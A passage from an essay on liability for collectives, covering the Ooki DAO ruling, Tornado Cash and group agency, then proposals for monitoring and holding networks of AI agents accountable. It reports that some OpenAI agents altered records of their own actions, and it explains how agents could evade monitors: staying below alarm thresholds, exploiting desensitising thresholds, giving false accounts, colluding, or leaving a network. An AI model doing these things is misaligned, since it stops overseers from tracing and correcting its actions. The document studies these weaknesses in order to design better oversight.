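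Single ownership also makes it easier to say who should answer for the harm. OpenAI chose the tasks, reduced the safeguards for the test and ran the agents, so nobody had to decide whether the collective itself could be responsible, which is harder to settle when an organisation has no managers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, businesses and users to secure the systems they control. This would be a sensible minimum, but it divides the duty by system. Even if each company secured its own agents, interactions between agents from different companies could still cause harm unless someone also had a duty to monitor those interactions.

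## The Ooki DAO judgment: liability for an organisation without managers

In September 2022 the CFTC, the US futures regulator, sued Ooki DAO, an organisation with no managers and no address that ran an online platform for betting on the prices of digital currencies. The platform's two founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, had run it through a company, bZeroX, until August 2021, when they handed control to the holders of its tokens. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022), one founder had told supporters before the handover that if regulators asked them to comply, they couldn't really do anything, because "we've given it all to the community".

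### How a DAO makes decisions

A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that runs a shared project through software and votes. The software sits on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. Programs on the blockchain, known as smart contracts, carry out trades and payments automatically. Members hold tradable tokens that give them votes. *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback* (Weiss, 2026) compares most DAOs to public companies, whose shareholders also vote on proposals. Unlike a company, however, a DAO may have no directors to manage it between votes.

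Ooki DAO's token holders discussed a proposal on an online forum and could then hold a non-binding poll. If support seemed sufficient, they held a binding vote on the blockchain, and people authorised by the DAO carried out the decision. In December 2021 the token holders voted to compensate users who had lost money in a theft, and to change the organisation's name from bZx DAO to Ooki DAO.

Members also voted on how to use the administrator keys, which could be used to rewrite the smart contracts, pause trading and move the funds the contracts held. bZeroX had used these keys to pause trading after two attacks in February 2020. After the handover, the platform could still be stopped, but only by a vote. This makes a DAO more like a committee than an ant colony, because its members knowingly make some decisions together.

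### Serving a lawsuit through a chat box

The platform let customers place bets several times larger than their stake. If a bet was five times the stake, a 4% rise in one currency against another earned 20% of the stake, and a 4% fall lost as much. US law requires anyone offering such bets to the general public to use a registered exchange, register as an intermediary and check customers' identities. bZeroX had done none of this and had advertised the lack of identity checks as an advantage, and the DAO carried on in the same way.

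On the day it sued the DAO, the CFTC settled with bZeroX and the founders. Suing the DAO was harder, because a court case cannot go ahead until the defendant has been served with the court papers. The CFTC sent them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them on its forum. Four outside groups, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, objected that this was not proper service and that a DAO could not be sued.

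Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected both objections in his *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). The papers had clearly arrived, since people were discussing them on the forum and token holders had held a poll on how to respond. As a precaution, Orrick also had the CFTC serve the founders, who still held tokens.

The outside groups argued that Ooki DAO was a technology, so suing it was like suing the internet. Orrick replied that the CFTC was suing the people who controlled the technology, as a group. The CFTC could have sued bZeroX for how it used the keys, so it could also sue the organisation that had taken them over.

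California law defines an unincorporated association as two or more people who have joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. Courts also ask whether the group uses a common name and whether fairness requires treating it as a legal entity. Orrick treated holding a token as consent, because holders who did not want a say in the DAO could have sold their tokens. The common purpose was to govern the DAO, which was lawful because people can run a platform like the DAO's legally if they follow the rules. On fairness, he wrote that the platform was unregistered and that "someone must be responsible".

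That last reason would be weak by itself, because the need for a responsible party does not show which party it should be. A better reason is that the token holders could have used the keys to pause the platform or change it to comply with the law, whereas ants on a bridge have no comparable control.

### A penalty that is hard to collect

Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 Orrick accepted the CFTC's factual allegations as true without a trial and granted it a default judgment. Legal experts cited in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* say such a judgment has limited power to set a precedent. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) treats the DAO as an association, which counts as a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act. It imposes a penalty of $643,542,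 or $214,514 for each of three violations. The court also permanently banned the DAO from trading and registration, and required companies hosting its website to take it down (CFTC, 2023).

Orrick called the DAO's failure to appear in court a strategic decision. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* instead attributes it to individual incentives, since anyone who defended the case would have borne a large expense for everyone else's benefit and become an obvious target for the penalty. The poll on how to respond gives Orrick's view some support, but each token holder had a good reason to stay away whatever the group preferred.

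The judgment is against the DAO itself, because the CFTC chose to sue the organisation and not its individual token holders. The DAO's treasury may have contained over $3 million, according to an unverified website that Kramer Levin cites, but the people able to release the money were probably outside the United States. If an association does not pay, California law may allow a creditor to pursue its members.

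About 1,200 blockchain addresses held the token, according to Blockworks' *CFTC Legally Served Ooki DAO via Website Help Bot, Court Rules*. An equal share of the penalty would be about $540 per address, but members of such associations are usually "jointly and severally" liable, so a creditor can demand the whole sum from any one of them. The creditor would first have to find out who controlled an address.

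Removing the website was more practical, because hosting companies can be identified and located, and they generally obey court orders. But this only made the platform harder to use, since people with enough technical skill can reach smart contracts without a website.

### Should one vote make someone liable?

Summer Mersinger, one of the CFTC's five commissioners, agreed that a DAO has to obey the law but objected to how her colleagues defined its members. They counted everyone who had voted their tokens, and used this to hold the founders personally liable for the DAO's violations as well as the company's. Mersinger (2022), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger*, gives the example of two token holders, A and B, and a single vote on a question unrelated to the law. If A votes and B does not, under their definition only A becomes liable for all the DAO's violations,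 even if A knew nothing about them.

Mersinger also objected that the CFTC had taken its rule from three private disputes, two over contracts and one over a broken leg. The Commodity Exchange Act already has its own rules on when one person is liable for another's violation, including one that covers people who knew of the wrongdoing and intentionally helped. She thought the founders clearly met this test, because they had set up the DAO to run the same platform and kept promoting it.

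Courts have since considered related questions in private lawsuits. Users who lost $1.7 million in the theft from bZx sued the DAO, its founders and two investors, claiming that the DAO's repayment plan would take thousands of years (Skadden's *Court Ruling Could Affect the Future Direction of DAOs* (2023)). In March 2023, a court let the case proceed on the theory that token holders were business partners (Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack*). In principle, that theory would put every holder's personal assets at risk, regardless of how much control they had (Goodwin's *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible* (2023)).

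In a later case, a court found it plausible that three large investors in another organisation, Lido DAO, were partners because they had taken a meaningful part in running it. It dismissed the claims against a fourth because the plaintiff had not alleged that this investor took part (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025)). The table applies these approaches to Mersinger's two holders and to a founder who knowingly sets up a DAO to avoid the law and votes in it.

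| Who counts | A, who voted once | B, who never voted | Founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFTC: holders who voted | Yes | No | Yes |
| Orrick: apparently all holders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lido ruling: investors who took a meaningful part | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Mersinger: people who knowingly helped | No | No | Yes |

Orrick determined who belonged to the DAO only to decide whether the CFTC could sue it, and he left open whether members would have to pay. In the two private suits, the courts decided only that the claims were plausible enough to continue.

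Mersinger's approach seems the fairest for personal liability, because it depends on what someone knew and did. The CFTC's approach also gives holders who would vote to stop illegal trading a reason to abstain, because voting creates liability and abstaining does not. Orrick's broader approach removes that reason, but only by extending liability to people who may have bought a few tokens and forgotten about them. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that someone who buys tokens might even become liable for what the DAO did before the purchase.

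### Tornado Cash and software that nobody can alter

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that mixes digital currency from many users, which makes it hard to trace whose money comes out. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money. But in 2020 its developers had permanently given up the ability to change its main contracts, and nobody held a key that could pause them. Kramer Levin noted in 2023 that the service was still running despite the sanctions.

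In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law allowed it to block property, and the court held that contracts nobody can own or control are not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two other charges.

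The rulings on Ooki DAO and Tornado Cash are compatible, because one concerned a group of people and the other concerned software. Together they give developers a perverse incentive to give up the keys that control their software. A DAO that keeps its keys can fix a fault or stop a theft, but its members may be liable if it fails to do so. Giving up the keys makes the software harder to regulate, but also makes its faults permanent. Regulators could reduce this incentive by holding developers accountable for releasing software that nobody can stop.

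### The law on DAOs in 2026

A DAO can avoid some of these problems by registering under a law that gives it a legal form and limits its members' liability. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* lists Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming as states that had such laws by 2023. In 2024 Wyoming added a legal form for nonprofit DAOs with at least 100 members. Under these laws, as in an ordinary company, creditors can normally claim the organisation's assets but not those of its members.

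In August 2026 Argentina's Senate was debating a company law reform that would give DAOs a legal framework, with Wyoming and the Cayman Islands as the main precedents (Medina, 2026, *Qué es una DAO y cuáles son sus dos antecedentes globales*).

US SEC staff said in November 2026 that token holders do not control a network just because they vote (Daodu, 2026, *SEC Staff Says Token Holders Who Vote Don't Automatically Control a Network*). This fits better with Mersinger's dissent than with the CFTC's 2022 position, but it is staff guidance from a different agency and does not determine who pays a DAO's debts. A DAO without a legal form therefore can't assume that decentralisation will protect it from a lawsuit, and its members still can't be sure whether they would have to pay.

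Some investors have also lost confidence in letting token holders decide everything. Weiss quotes Ali Yahya, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as concluding after ten years of DAOs that "direct democracy is a bad idea". Giving elected managers more power would make it easier to identify who was responsible.

### Many hands and responsibility gaps

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is morally responsible for the result. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff had all contributed to the accidents, and no single mistake explained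 them.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create responsibility gaps, because their makers can no longer fully predict or control what they do. In a responsibility gap, some of the harm remains unaccounted for even after everyone has received their fair share of blame. This differs from the problem of many hands, where several people may each deserve part of the blame and the difficulty is finding them and deciding each person's share.

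Ooki DAO was mostly a problem of many hands, in which responsibility is spread across many people. The founders knew what the platform did, and the token holders could have changed it. The founders hoped to create a responsibility gap, but they mainly made the responsible people hard to find.

Real gaps can still arise when people decide as a group. Suppose three members of a DAO must decide whether to pause trading because of a software flaw. They agree to pause only if the flaw is serious and thieves can exploit it.

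| | Is it serious? | Can thieves exploit it? | Pause trading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Trading continues, and thieves exploit the flaw. Members 2 and 3 were each wrong about one fact, but their mistakes may have been reasonable, and each voted consistently with what they believed. The group's position was inconsistent, because a majority recognised each fact but a majority still voted against the pause. Blaming only the members would miss the fault in how the group combined their views.

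### Christian List on groups as agents

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit used cases like this in their book *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that a group can be an agent in its own right. In an interview published by Franklin and Rachman (2026) in *Q&A*, List says that an agent must represent its environment in some way, have goals, and be able to act on its environment to pursue them. A crowd flowing through a public space can have emergent properties without meeting these conditions.

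Ooki DAO arguably met all three of List's conditions. Its forum and polls let it form a view of its situation, it aimed to run the platform and earn fees, and its keys and treasury allowed it to act. Orrick did not have to decide whether it was an agent in this sense, because the legal test required only a common purpose, a common name and fairness. But the conditions help explain why suing the group made sense, since a group that can take in information and act on it can, in principle, respond to a court order.

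Many orderly systems fail the test. The populations in the naming game had no goal as a group when they settled on a letter, so blaming a population would be pointless. The agents of July 2026 are harder to classify because they shared information and pursued some joint projects, but each also had its own task.

In the interview, List describes corporations and churches as artificial agents that existed long before AI, so corporate law could serve as a template for AI systems. A corporation can be liable for a harm and have to pay compensation even if no employee, manager or board member is individually liable. List asks whether harm by AI systems that nobody can trace to particular people should be treated like an avalanche, for which no one is to blame, or whether society should find a way to close this gap in responsibility.

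When List was asked whether recent AI systems show early signs of group agency, he described a separate effect, in which pooling many people's judgements produces a better answer than most of them would give alone. In a study from the 1990s, Nicholas Miller took the most common answer to each question in students' multiple-choice exams. Together, these answers scored much higher than the average student did.

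A theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet explains why. If three people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 65% of the time. With 101 people, the figure rises to about 98%. The students shared no plan and could not act together, so good collective performance is not enough to show that a group of AI systems is an agent.

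### What if the group has no assets?

When a group becomes a legal person, people it has harmed can sue it, which helps to close a responsibility gap. But its members usually stop being liable for its debts, which can widen the gap if the group has nothing to pay with. For example, someone could register a DAO, keep its treasury almost empty and collect the profits elsewhere.

A DAO can also break up more easily than most companies. Its members can sell their tokens, and if the software is public, someone can copy it and start again under another name. A penalty against the old organisation would then punish nobody with a stake in it. Lawmakers could require a DAO to hold a minimum amount of money or insurance and name someone to receive legal papers before its members get limited liability. These conditions would have prevented much of the trouble in the Ooki case, but they only work for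 groups that choose to register.

The problem is worse for a group of AI agents. As List points out, a court can take a corporation's assets, but the equivalent for an AI system is unclear. A fine deters a company because its owners lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. A group of AI agents may own nothing, and deleting it may achieve little if someone can start the same agents again with the same instructions. Franklin mentions in the interview that Argentina's government is considering letting AI systems run corporations. Such a corporation could at least own assets, but victims' compensation would still depend on how much money people chose to put into it.

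### Deployers, owners and members

There is a strong case for holding deployers, the people or companies that put AI agents to work, responsible for harm the agents cause. Deployers choose the task, can test the agents beforehand, and can usually stop them. They also benefit from the work and can buy insurance. Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for software producers, meaning they pay for harm their software causes even if nobody can prove they were careless. Applying this rule to deployers would spare victims from reconstructing what thousands of agents did, though it could discourage useful projects whose risks are hard to insure.

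Owners are a sensible second choice to hold liable when they take the profits or can replace the people in charge. Ordinary members are usually a poor choice, because many have little influence and cannot know what the others will do. Their liability could reasonably depend on how much control they have, so someone with 30% of the votes who blocks a necessary repair would be liable for more than someone with a single token.

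Deployer liability works less well when agents from a hundred companies cause harm together and each company's agents behaved acceptably. Technical records may help divide responsibility, but sometimes no division will be convincing. Insurance offers a partial answer. In Britain, a fund paid for by motor insurers compensates people injured by untraced drivers. A similar fund paid for by companies that deploy AI agents could compensate victims even when nobody can tell which agents were to blame. By itself, the fund would do little to make any one company more careful, because each would pay only a small part of the cost of the harm its agents helped cause.

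## Proposals for accountability inside networks of AI agents

A compensation fund helps only after harm has been done. Some researchers would build accountability into the network, so that software records what agents do, detects harmful patterns of behaviour as they form and corrects the agents responsible. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) describes such a system in unusual detail, with formulas, proofs and 87,480 simulation runs. (MAS stands for multi-agent systems.) The design covers all four tasks of oversight, but some parts are more convincing than others.

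### Recording who influenced whom

At each step, every agent sends a 40-byte record containing the time, its identity, its reward, and hashes of what it observed and did. A hash is a short code calculated from data. It changes if the data changes, but nobody can use it to work out the data. Servers link the records so that any later change would show, and sign a snapshot every 256 steps.

A hash can prove that a copy of the data is genuine, but an investigator would need the original data to see what the agent did. Alqithami recommends deleting that data once the hashes are safely stored, to protect the privacy of people whose data the agents handle. Deleting it also removes much of the information needed to explain the agent's actions.

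The software then looks for influence between events using Granger tests, which check whether one series of numbers helps predict another. These tests can give false positives when events share a cause, as when ten agents all react to the same feedback. There is also little data to test here, since the reward seems to be the only measurement that the hashes don't hide.

When a test finds influence, the software links the earlier event to the later one. An agent's responsibility for an event depends on the chains of links that lead from its actions to that event:

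agent's share = sum of 0.8^(number of links) over the agent's chains / the same sum over all agents' chains

Suppose agent B's action influenced agent A's action, which caused a violation. A's chain has one link and a weight of 0.8, while B's has two links and a weight of 0.64, so A gets 56% of the responsibility and B gets 44%. If B had instead influenced ten agents that each contributed directly, B would still get 44% and each of the ten would get less than 6%. The formula can therefore identify an instigator that works through many others, but it counts links without measuring how much each one mattered. Alqithami calls the scores "Shapley-style", although this formula never compares outcomes with and without an agent, so it can't show whether stopping B would have prevented the violation.

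### Noticing a harmful habit as it forms

Designers first have to define what counts as harm and choose a number, Z, that measures it. Z could be the inequality of the agents' rewards, the similarity of two agents' actions as a sign of collusion, or the length of a queue. The software keeps a running total:

S = max(0, previous S + Z − normal level − allowance)

It raises an alarm when S passes a threshold and resets S to zero. Suppose inequality is normally 0.20, the allowance is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.10. A single jump to 0.30 adds only 0.08 to S, and the next four normal steps remove it. A lasting rise to 0.25 adds 0.03 per step and sets off the alarm on the fourth step. This works well for catching small, persistent changes that an observer looking at any one moment would probably dismiss.

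The threshold also adjusts itself, rising after each alarm and falling slightly when there is none, so that alarms settle at a chosen rate. Alqithami proves that this controls false alarms when nothing is wrong. However, the threshold rises after true alarms too, so if a harm persists and keeps setting off alarms, the software gradually becomes less sensitive to it.

### Penalties, patches and a flawed guarantee

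After an alarm, the software ranks agents by their responsibility over the last 25 steps and lowers the top-ranked agents' rewards for the next 25. An agent penalised twice within 100 seconds gets a "policy patch", a small neural network that blocks outputs that would break the rule. If the software detects signs of collusion, it can weaken the connection between two agents. Three separate alarms within five minutes freeze all learning and bring in a human operator.

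Alqithami argues that the penalties keep the long-run share of violations below a ceiling:

ceiling = α × H / (λ × H − g)

Here α is the false-alarm rate, H the number of steps a penalty lasts, λ the penalty per step, and g the most a hostile agent can gain per step. The theorem requires the total penalty, λ × H, to be greater than g. If α is 0.05, H is 25, λ is 0.5 and g is 2, the total penalty is 12.5 and the ceiling is 12%.

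But a hostile agent that gains 2 per step earns 50 over those 25 steps and loses at most 12.5, so it does better by continuing. The condition wrongly compares a total penalty with a gain per step. With a λ of 0.1, the condition still holds and the "ceiling" is 250%. Penalties also influence only agents that learn from the reward the software controls, and a hostile agent may not learn from it.

### What the simulations found

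The simulated agents played two games. In one they requested shares of a limited resource, and very large requests counted as violations. In the other they chose how much to contribute to a common pot, and contributing too little counted as a violation. The main runs had 10, 50 or 100 agents and lasted 2,000 steps. In some of these runs, 5% or 10% of the agents turned hostile at step 200.

In 96% of the 324 combinations of settings, agents that learned with oversight committed fewer violations than agents that learned without it. The median reduction was 11.9%, and the agents' total reward hardly changed. The table gives the violation rate in the resource game without hostile agents.

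| Agents | No oversight | Full framework | Patches only | Penalties only | Fixed limit on every agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 41% | 41% | 52% | 0% |
| 50 | 75% | 63% | 63% | 75% | 0% |
| 100 | 71% | 63% | 63% | 71% | 0% |

The patches produced practically all of the benefit, although Alqithami's conclusion credits the penalties. A version without responsibility scores also performed no better than having no oversight, presumably because it could not choose which agents to patch.

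The last column poses the biggest problem for the framework, because a fixed limit on every agent prevented all violations and the agents also earned more in total. Alqithami treats this limit as an ideal for comparison, since it requires knowing in advance which actions break the rule. But a patch requires the same knowledge, so engineers who can write a patch could install it in every agent from the start. The framework would be more useful in two cases that the simulations did not test: where restricting every agent is too burdensome, or where harm appears only at the group level and nobody can write a limit for single agents.

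The benefit also shrank in larger groups. With 500 agents, the reduction was 1.5% without hostile agents and 4.1% when 5% were hostile.

Detection worked better. The first alarm came a median of 71 steps after an attack began. When 10% of agents were hostile, the agent with the highest score was one of them in 97% of the cases where the software produced a score, compared with 10% for a random guess. These hostile agents do not seem to have tried to hide, though Alqithami assumes that real ones may know the alarm thresholds and stay just below them.

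The simulations used an ordinary log, so they did not test the hashes and signatures. Alqithami's storage estimate is also too low. A hundred agents that each write 40 bytes per step for a million steps produce 4 gigabytes, which is about eight times the estimate but still cheap to store.

### Is the monitor a central controller?

The part that raises alarms, calculates scores and intervenes is called the governor. It runs on several servers, each with part of the records, so the system can survive the loss of a machine. The servers share the work, but authority is still centralised because the same norms apply everywhere and the governor can change any agent's rewards, behaviour or connections.

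It intervenes only after an alarm, though, much like the observer/controller design for traffic signals. The agents' ordinary decisions remain decentralised but subject to central oversight. This arrangement is reasonable for a company that runs all the agents itself. In a network with many owners, each owner would have to let an outsider load code into its agents, and few would agree unless a law or contract required it.

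### Checking messages while the system runs

*RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a monitor that needs much less power over the agents. The monitor receives a copy of every message and checks it against a written protocol. If a message breaks the protocol, a separate agent can warn those involved, who then decide what to do. This method is called runtime verification because it checks what a system does while it runs, instead of proving beforehand what it could do.

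Their example is a system that helps hospital staff allocate beds. One rule says that when staff have asked for a check of a proposed allocation and received a result, they have to respond to it before changing the subject. For instance, they can accept the allocation, reject it or ask for a better one. Another rule covers any two agents, x and y:

question from x to y, then answer from y to x, repeated any number of times

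If Ana asks Ben a question, the next message must be Ben's answer. Taken literally, the rule would also be broken if Carla asked David something before Ben answered, so a busy network would need a version that applies to each conversation separately.

This kind of monitor can explain a problem clearly because it can identify the message and the rule it broke. But Engelmann and colleagues don't report how many problems it catches or how quickly. It also can't detect a problem when every message is allowed, as in the naming game, where permitted choices together produced a bias.

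Some of the same researchers had earlier divided a protocol among several monitors, each checking it from one agent's perspective. This means no single monitor has to observe everything, but someone still has to write a protocol that all the agents follow.

### Explaining conduct by roles and rules

Knowing which rule was broken often doesn't explain why the agents were interacting that way. In *Perspectives on the Explanation of Organizations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues suggest looking at the organisation the agents belong to: its purpose, its structure of roles, its plans for dividing the work, and its norms and sanctions. In their example, an organisation's productivity falls after operators postpone tasks and a manager follows a new procedure. Nobody intended the fall, so asking each member for their reasons would not explain it. A useful explanation might be that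 the new procedure gave one role more work than whoever held it had time to do.

The table shows who can give such explanations in different types of organisation.

| How the organisation arose | Do its agents know about it? | Who can explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| It emerged from interaction, as in an ant colony | No | An outside observer |
| Agents built it by cooperating | Each has a partial view | Observers and agents, whose accounts may conflict |
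| A designer built it into the agents' code | No | Observers and the designer |
| Designers or agents wrote rules that agents can read | Yes | Observers, designers and agents |

The OpenAI agents of July 2026 fit the second row best, because even the founder of their main message board misunderstood how the group had formed.

Written roles and rules would let agents give better explanations, but an agent can cite a rule that permits its action even if the rule had nothing to do with why it acted. Yan and colleagues note this difference between justifying a decision and explaining it. They present their proposal as an early idea and have not built or tested it. One test would be whether the agents' explanations help people predict what happens when a role or rule changes.

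### Agents that answer to one another

In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) treat accountability as a conversation. One party gives an account of what it did, and the other questions it, judges its conduct, and may order a remedy. The remedy could be correcting the failure, a penalty, compensation, or a change to prevent a repeat. Cranefield and Oren want software agents to be able to take either role.

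In a fictional example, robots from several countries help after an earthquake. A supply robot makes way for a rescue robot, takes another route and meets an obstacle that isn't on its map. The delivery is hours late, and injured people get worse. The human operator asks the supply robot why it did not request a new aerial survey. It replies that its rules allow a request only if the map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old.

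The operator lowers the limit to one hour for all robots and orders more frequent surveys, which postpones drone maintenance. A few days later, several drones stop working. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator had not consulted a technician, and consulting one then becomes a new rule.

The conversation revealed a faulty rule that a responsibility score would not have shown, because the supply robot had followed its rules. The person who changed the rules also had to answer for the result, whereas Alqithami's governor answers to nobody in the network. But each failure in the story led to another rule or check, and Cranefield and Oren recognise the risk of growing bureaucracy.

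Several practical problems remain open. An agent has to decide what to record before it knows what anyone will ask. Recording everything could expose private information, but if it records too little, it can't explain what it did. Deciding when an excuse is good enough is also hard. A city that maintains its storm drains for a 1-in-20-year downpour can defend itself after a much worse flood by showing that other cities do the same. AI agents have few such standards so far.

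Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda but no experiment, and the robots in their story tell the truth. Real agents might not, and some of the OpenAI agents altered records of their own actions. An agent's account would be more reliable if the questioner could check it against a log that the agent cannot edit, so this proposal and Alqithami's could complement each other. The story also gives one operator authority over robots from many countries, whereas companies whose agents trade with one another usually have no shared authority above them.

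### Markets designed for agents

When agents have many owners, it may be easier to regulate the place where they meet than to regulate each agent. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call the markets in which AI agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy". They consider whether people designed it or it emerged on its own, and how permeable it is, meaning how easily events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa. They think current trends lead to a highly permeable economy that nobody designed, in which something like the Flash Crash could harm people outside it.

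One proposal is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. If the agents' market collapsed, these controls could slow the spread of losses before anyone had explained the collapse. But a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents have to buy things that people want. No single company can set the degree of separation, because the controls achieve little if another company lets agents exchange money freely.

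They also propose auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget, an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Suppose two agents have 100 credits each and bid for a fast computing slot and a dataset. The first agent gets the slot for 70 credits, and the second gets the dataset for 30. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if the first agent's user prefers the slot and 30 credits to the dataset and 70 credits, and the second agent's user prefers the reverse.

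Equal budgets do not make the agents equally good at bargaining, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Baronchelli describes an experiment from December 2025 in which Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell items for 69 of its employees. In some runs, each person had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. People with the stronger one earned more as sellers and paid less as buyers. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker. Yet people with the weaker agent rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger one did. They had no way to know what a better agent would have got, so complaints would not have revealed the problem in a market that relied on them.

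People without an agent could do even worse. Baronchelli cites research in which language models, choosing between comparable products or academic papers, favoured descriptions written by language models more than human judges did.

Tomašev and colleagues hope that reputation will keep agents honest, because an agent that cheats would lose future business. This works only if an agent can't easily return under another name, so they also discuss registration and credentials. They have not built a market of AI agents that works this way, and their evidence comes from related experiments and from markets between people.

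### Why good behaviour may not last

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) explains why training each agent well may not be enough. In its example, a hundred fishing boats hear a radio warning of whales ahead. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a catch. If the ten face no consequences, fewer boats will probably turn back next time.

Bariach and Law use the term "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that aligning each agent separately does not make predictable. They expect such swarms because well-behaved agents can still produce a bad result together, and because some agents in any open environment will be badly aligned or deliberately unaligned. They consider training individual agents essential, but want equal investment in the rules and incentives of the environment.

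The essay argues by analogy and reports no experiment, but simple arithmetic supports it. If an illegal catch is worth 10 and the fine is 50, fishing is still profitable when the authorities fine only one boat in ten, because the average fine per boat is 5. Training can make an agent obey anyway, but its owner may then replace it with one that earns more.

### One authority or divided powers

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people could escape a life of conflict only by submitting to a common power. A single authority over AI agents could see every part of the network and stop all of it at once, as OpenAI can now do with its own research. But nobody could easily correct the authority if its rules were wrong, and if it were a platform that earned a fee on every trade, it would have a reason to tolerate harmful trades.

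Baronchelli expects several such authorities, with a few platforms each tightly controlling its own agents and nobody able to settle disputes between them. He prefers to divide powers among institutions, as markets do, and asks whether a person harmed by many agents' combined actions can reach someone with the authority to remedy the harm. This test is useful because the victim doesn't need to know which agent was responsible.

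In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom gave strong evidence that people can govern shared resources without a single ruler. She studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed themselves, some for centuries, and identified eight principles behind those that lasted. The second column below shows one way to apply these principles to AI agents.

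| Ostrom's principle | Possible rule for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Every agent has a registered owner |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Share trading and hotel booking have different limits |
| Users can help change the rules | Owners and affected people have a vote |
| Monitors answer to the users | Users can inspect and replace the monitor |
| Graduated sanctions | First a warning, then a smaller budget, then exclusion |
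| Cheap ways to settle disputes | An independent body holds quick hearings |
| Governments respect the users' right to organise | The law lets markets make and enforce their own rules |
| Large systems have several layers | Each market governs itself within common limits |

Alqithami's framework has graduated sanctions, but the agents' owners cannot replace the governor or vote on its norms. Ostrom's cases also show the value of rules that neighbours can check. In the Swiss village of Törbel, nobody was allowed to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A similar rule for agents might limit how many requests each owner can have open at once.

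The comparison has limits, because Ostrom's communities had between about 50 and 15,000 members, most of whom expected to stay. An owner can create a thousand AI agents in a minute and delete them just as quickly. Tomašev and colleagues mention simulations, inspired by her work, in which groups of AI agents must share a resource without exhausting it, but these simulations do not test her eight principles.

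Dividing powers also makes emergencies harder to handle. In the Flash Crash, the exchanges did not coordinate a slowdown in trading, and their incompatible records made it take longer to explain what had happened. It therefore seems best to divide the power to make rules and hear complaints, but to agree in advance on a common emergency stop and a common format for records.

### When agents hide or leave

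All of these designs are weaker against agents that conceal what they do or leave the network.

| Design | Who has to cooperate | If an agent conceals its actions | If an agent leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive accountability | Every owner, by giving the governor access | The log reveals later changes, but not false entries or messages sent elsewhere | Penalties and patches no longer reach it |
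| Runtime checking | Whoever runs the message system | The monitor misses other channels and hidden meanings | Its past messages may still be available |
| Organisation-based explanation | Designers, by writing down roles and rules | It can cite a rule to hide its real reason | Its former role can still explain part of what happened |
| Accountable agents | Both parties, and someone able to enforce a remedy | It can give a false account | Nobody can question it |
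| Designed markets | Platforms, owners and regulators | It can collude while keeping a good reputation | Its owner can send another under a new name |
| Divided powers | Institutions, by sharing records | It can exploit gaps between their records | It can move to a market with weaker rules |

Concealment is harder when several parties keep records, because an agent that falsifies its own log would also have to change the logs of the agents it dealt with. This doesn't help if all the parties are colluding.

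An agent's departure from a market matters less if a person or company remains accountable for it. A market could require a deposit from every owner and keep it for some months after the agents leave, much as a DAO might have to hold a minimum amount of money. Victims could then claim against the deposit even if the agents no longer existed, and a court would not have to decide whether a group of agents is a legal person. But a deposit large enough to cover serious harm could keep out small users.
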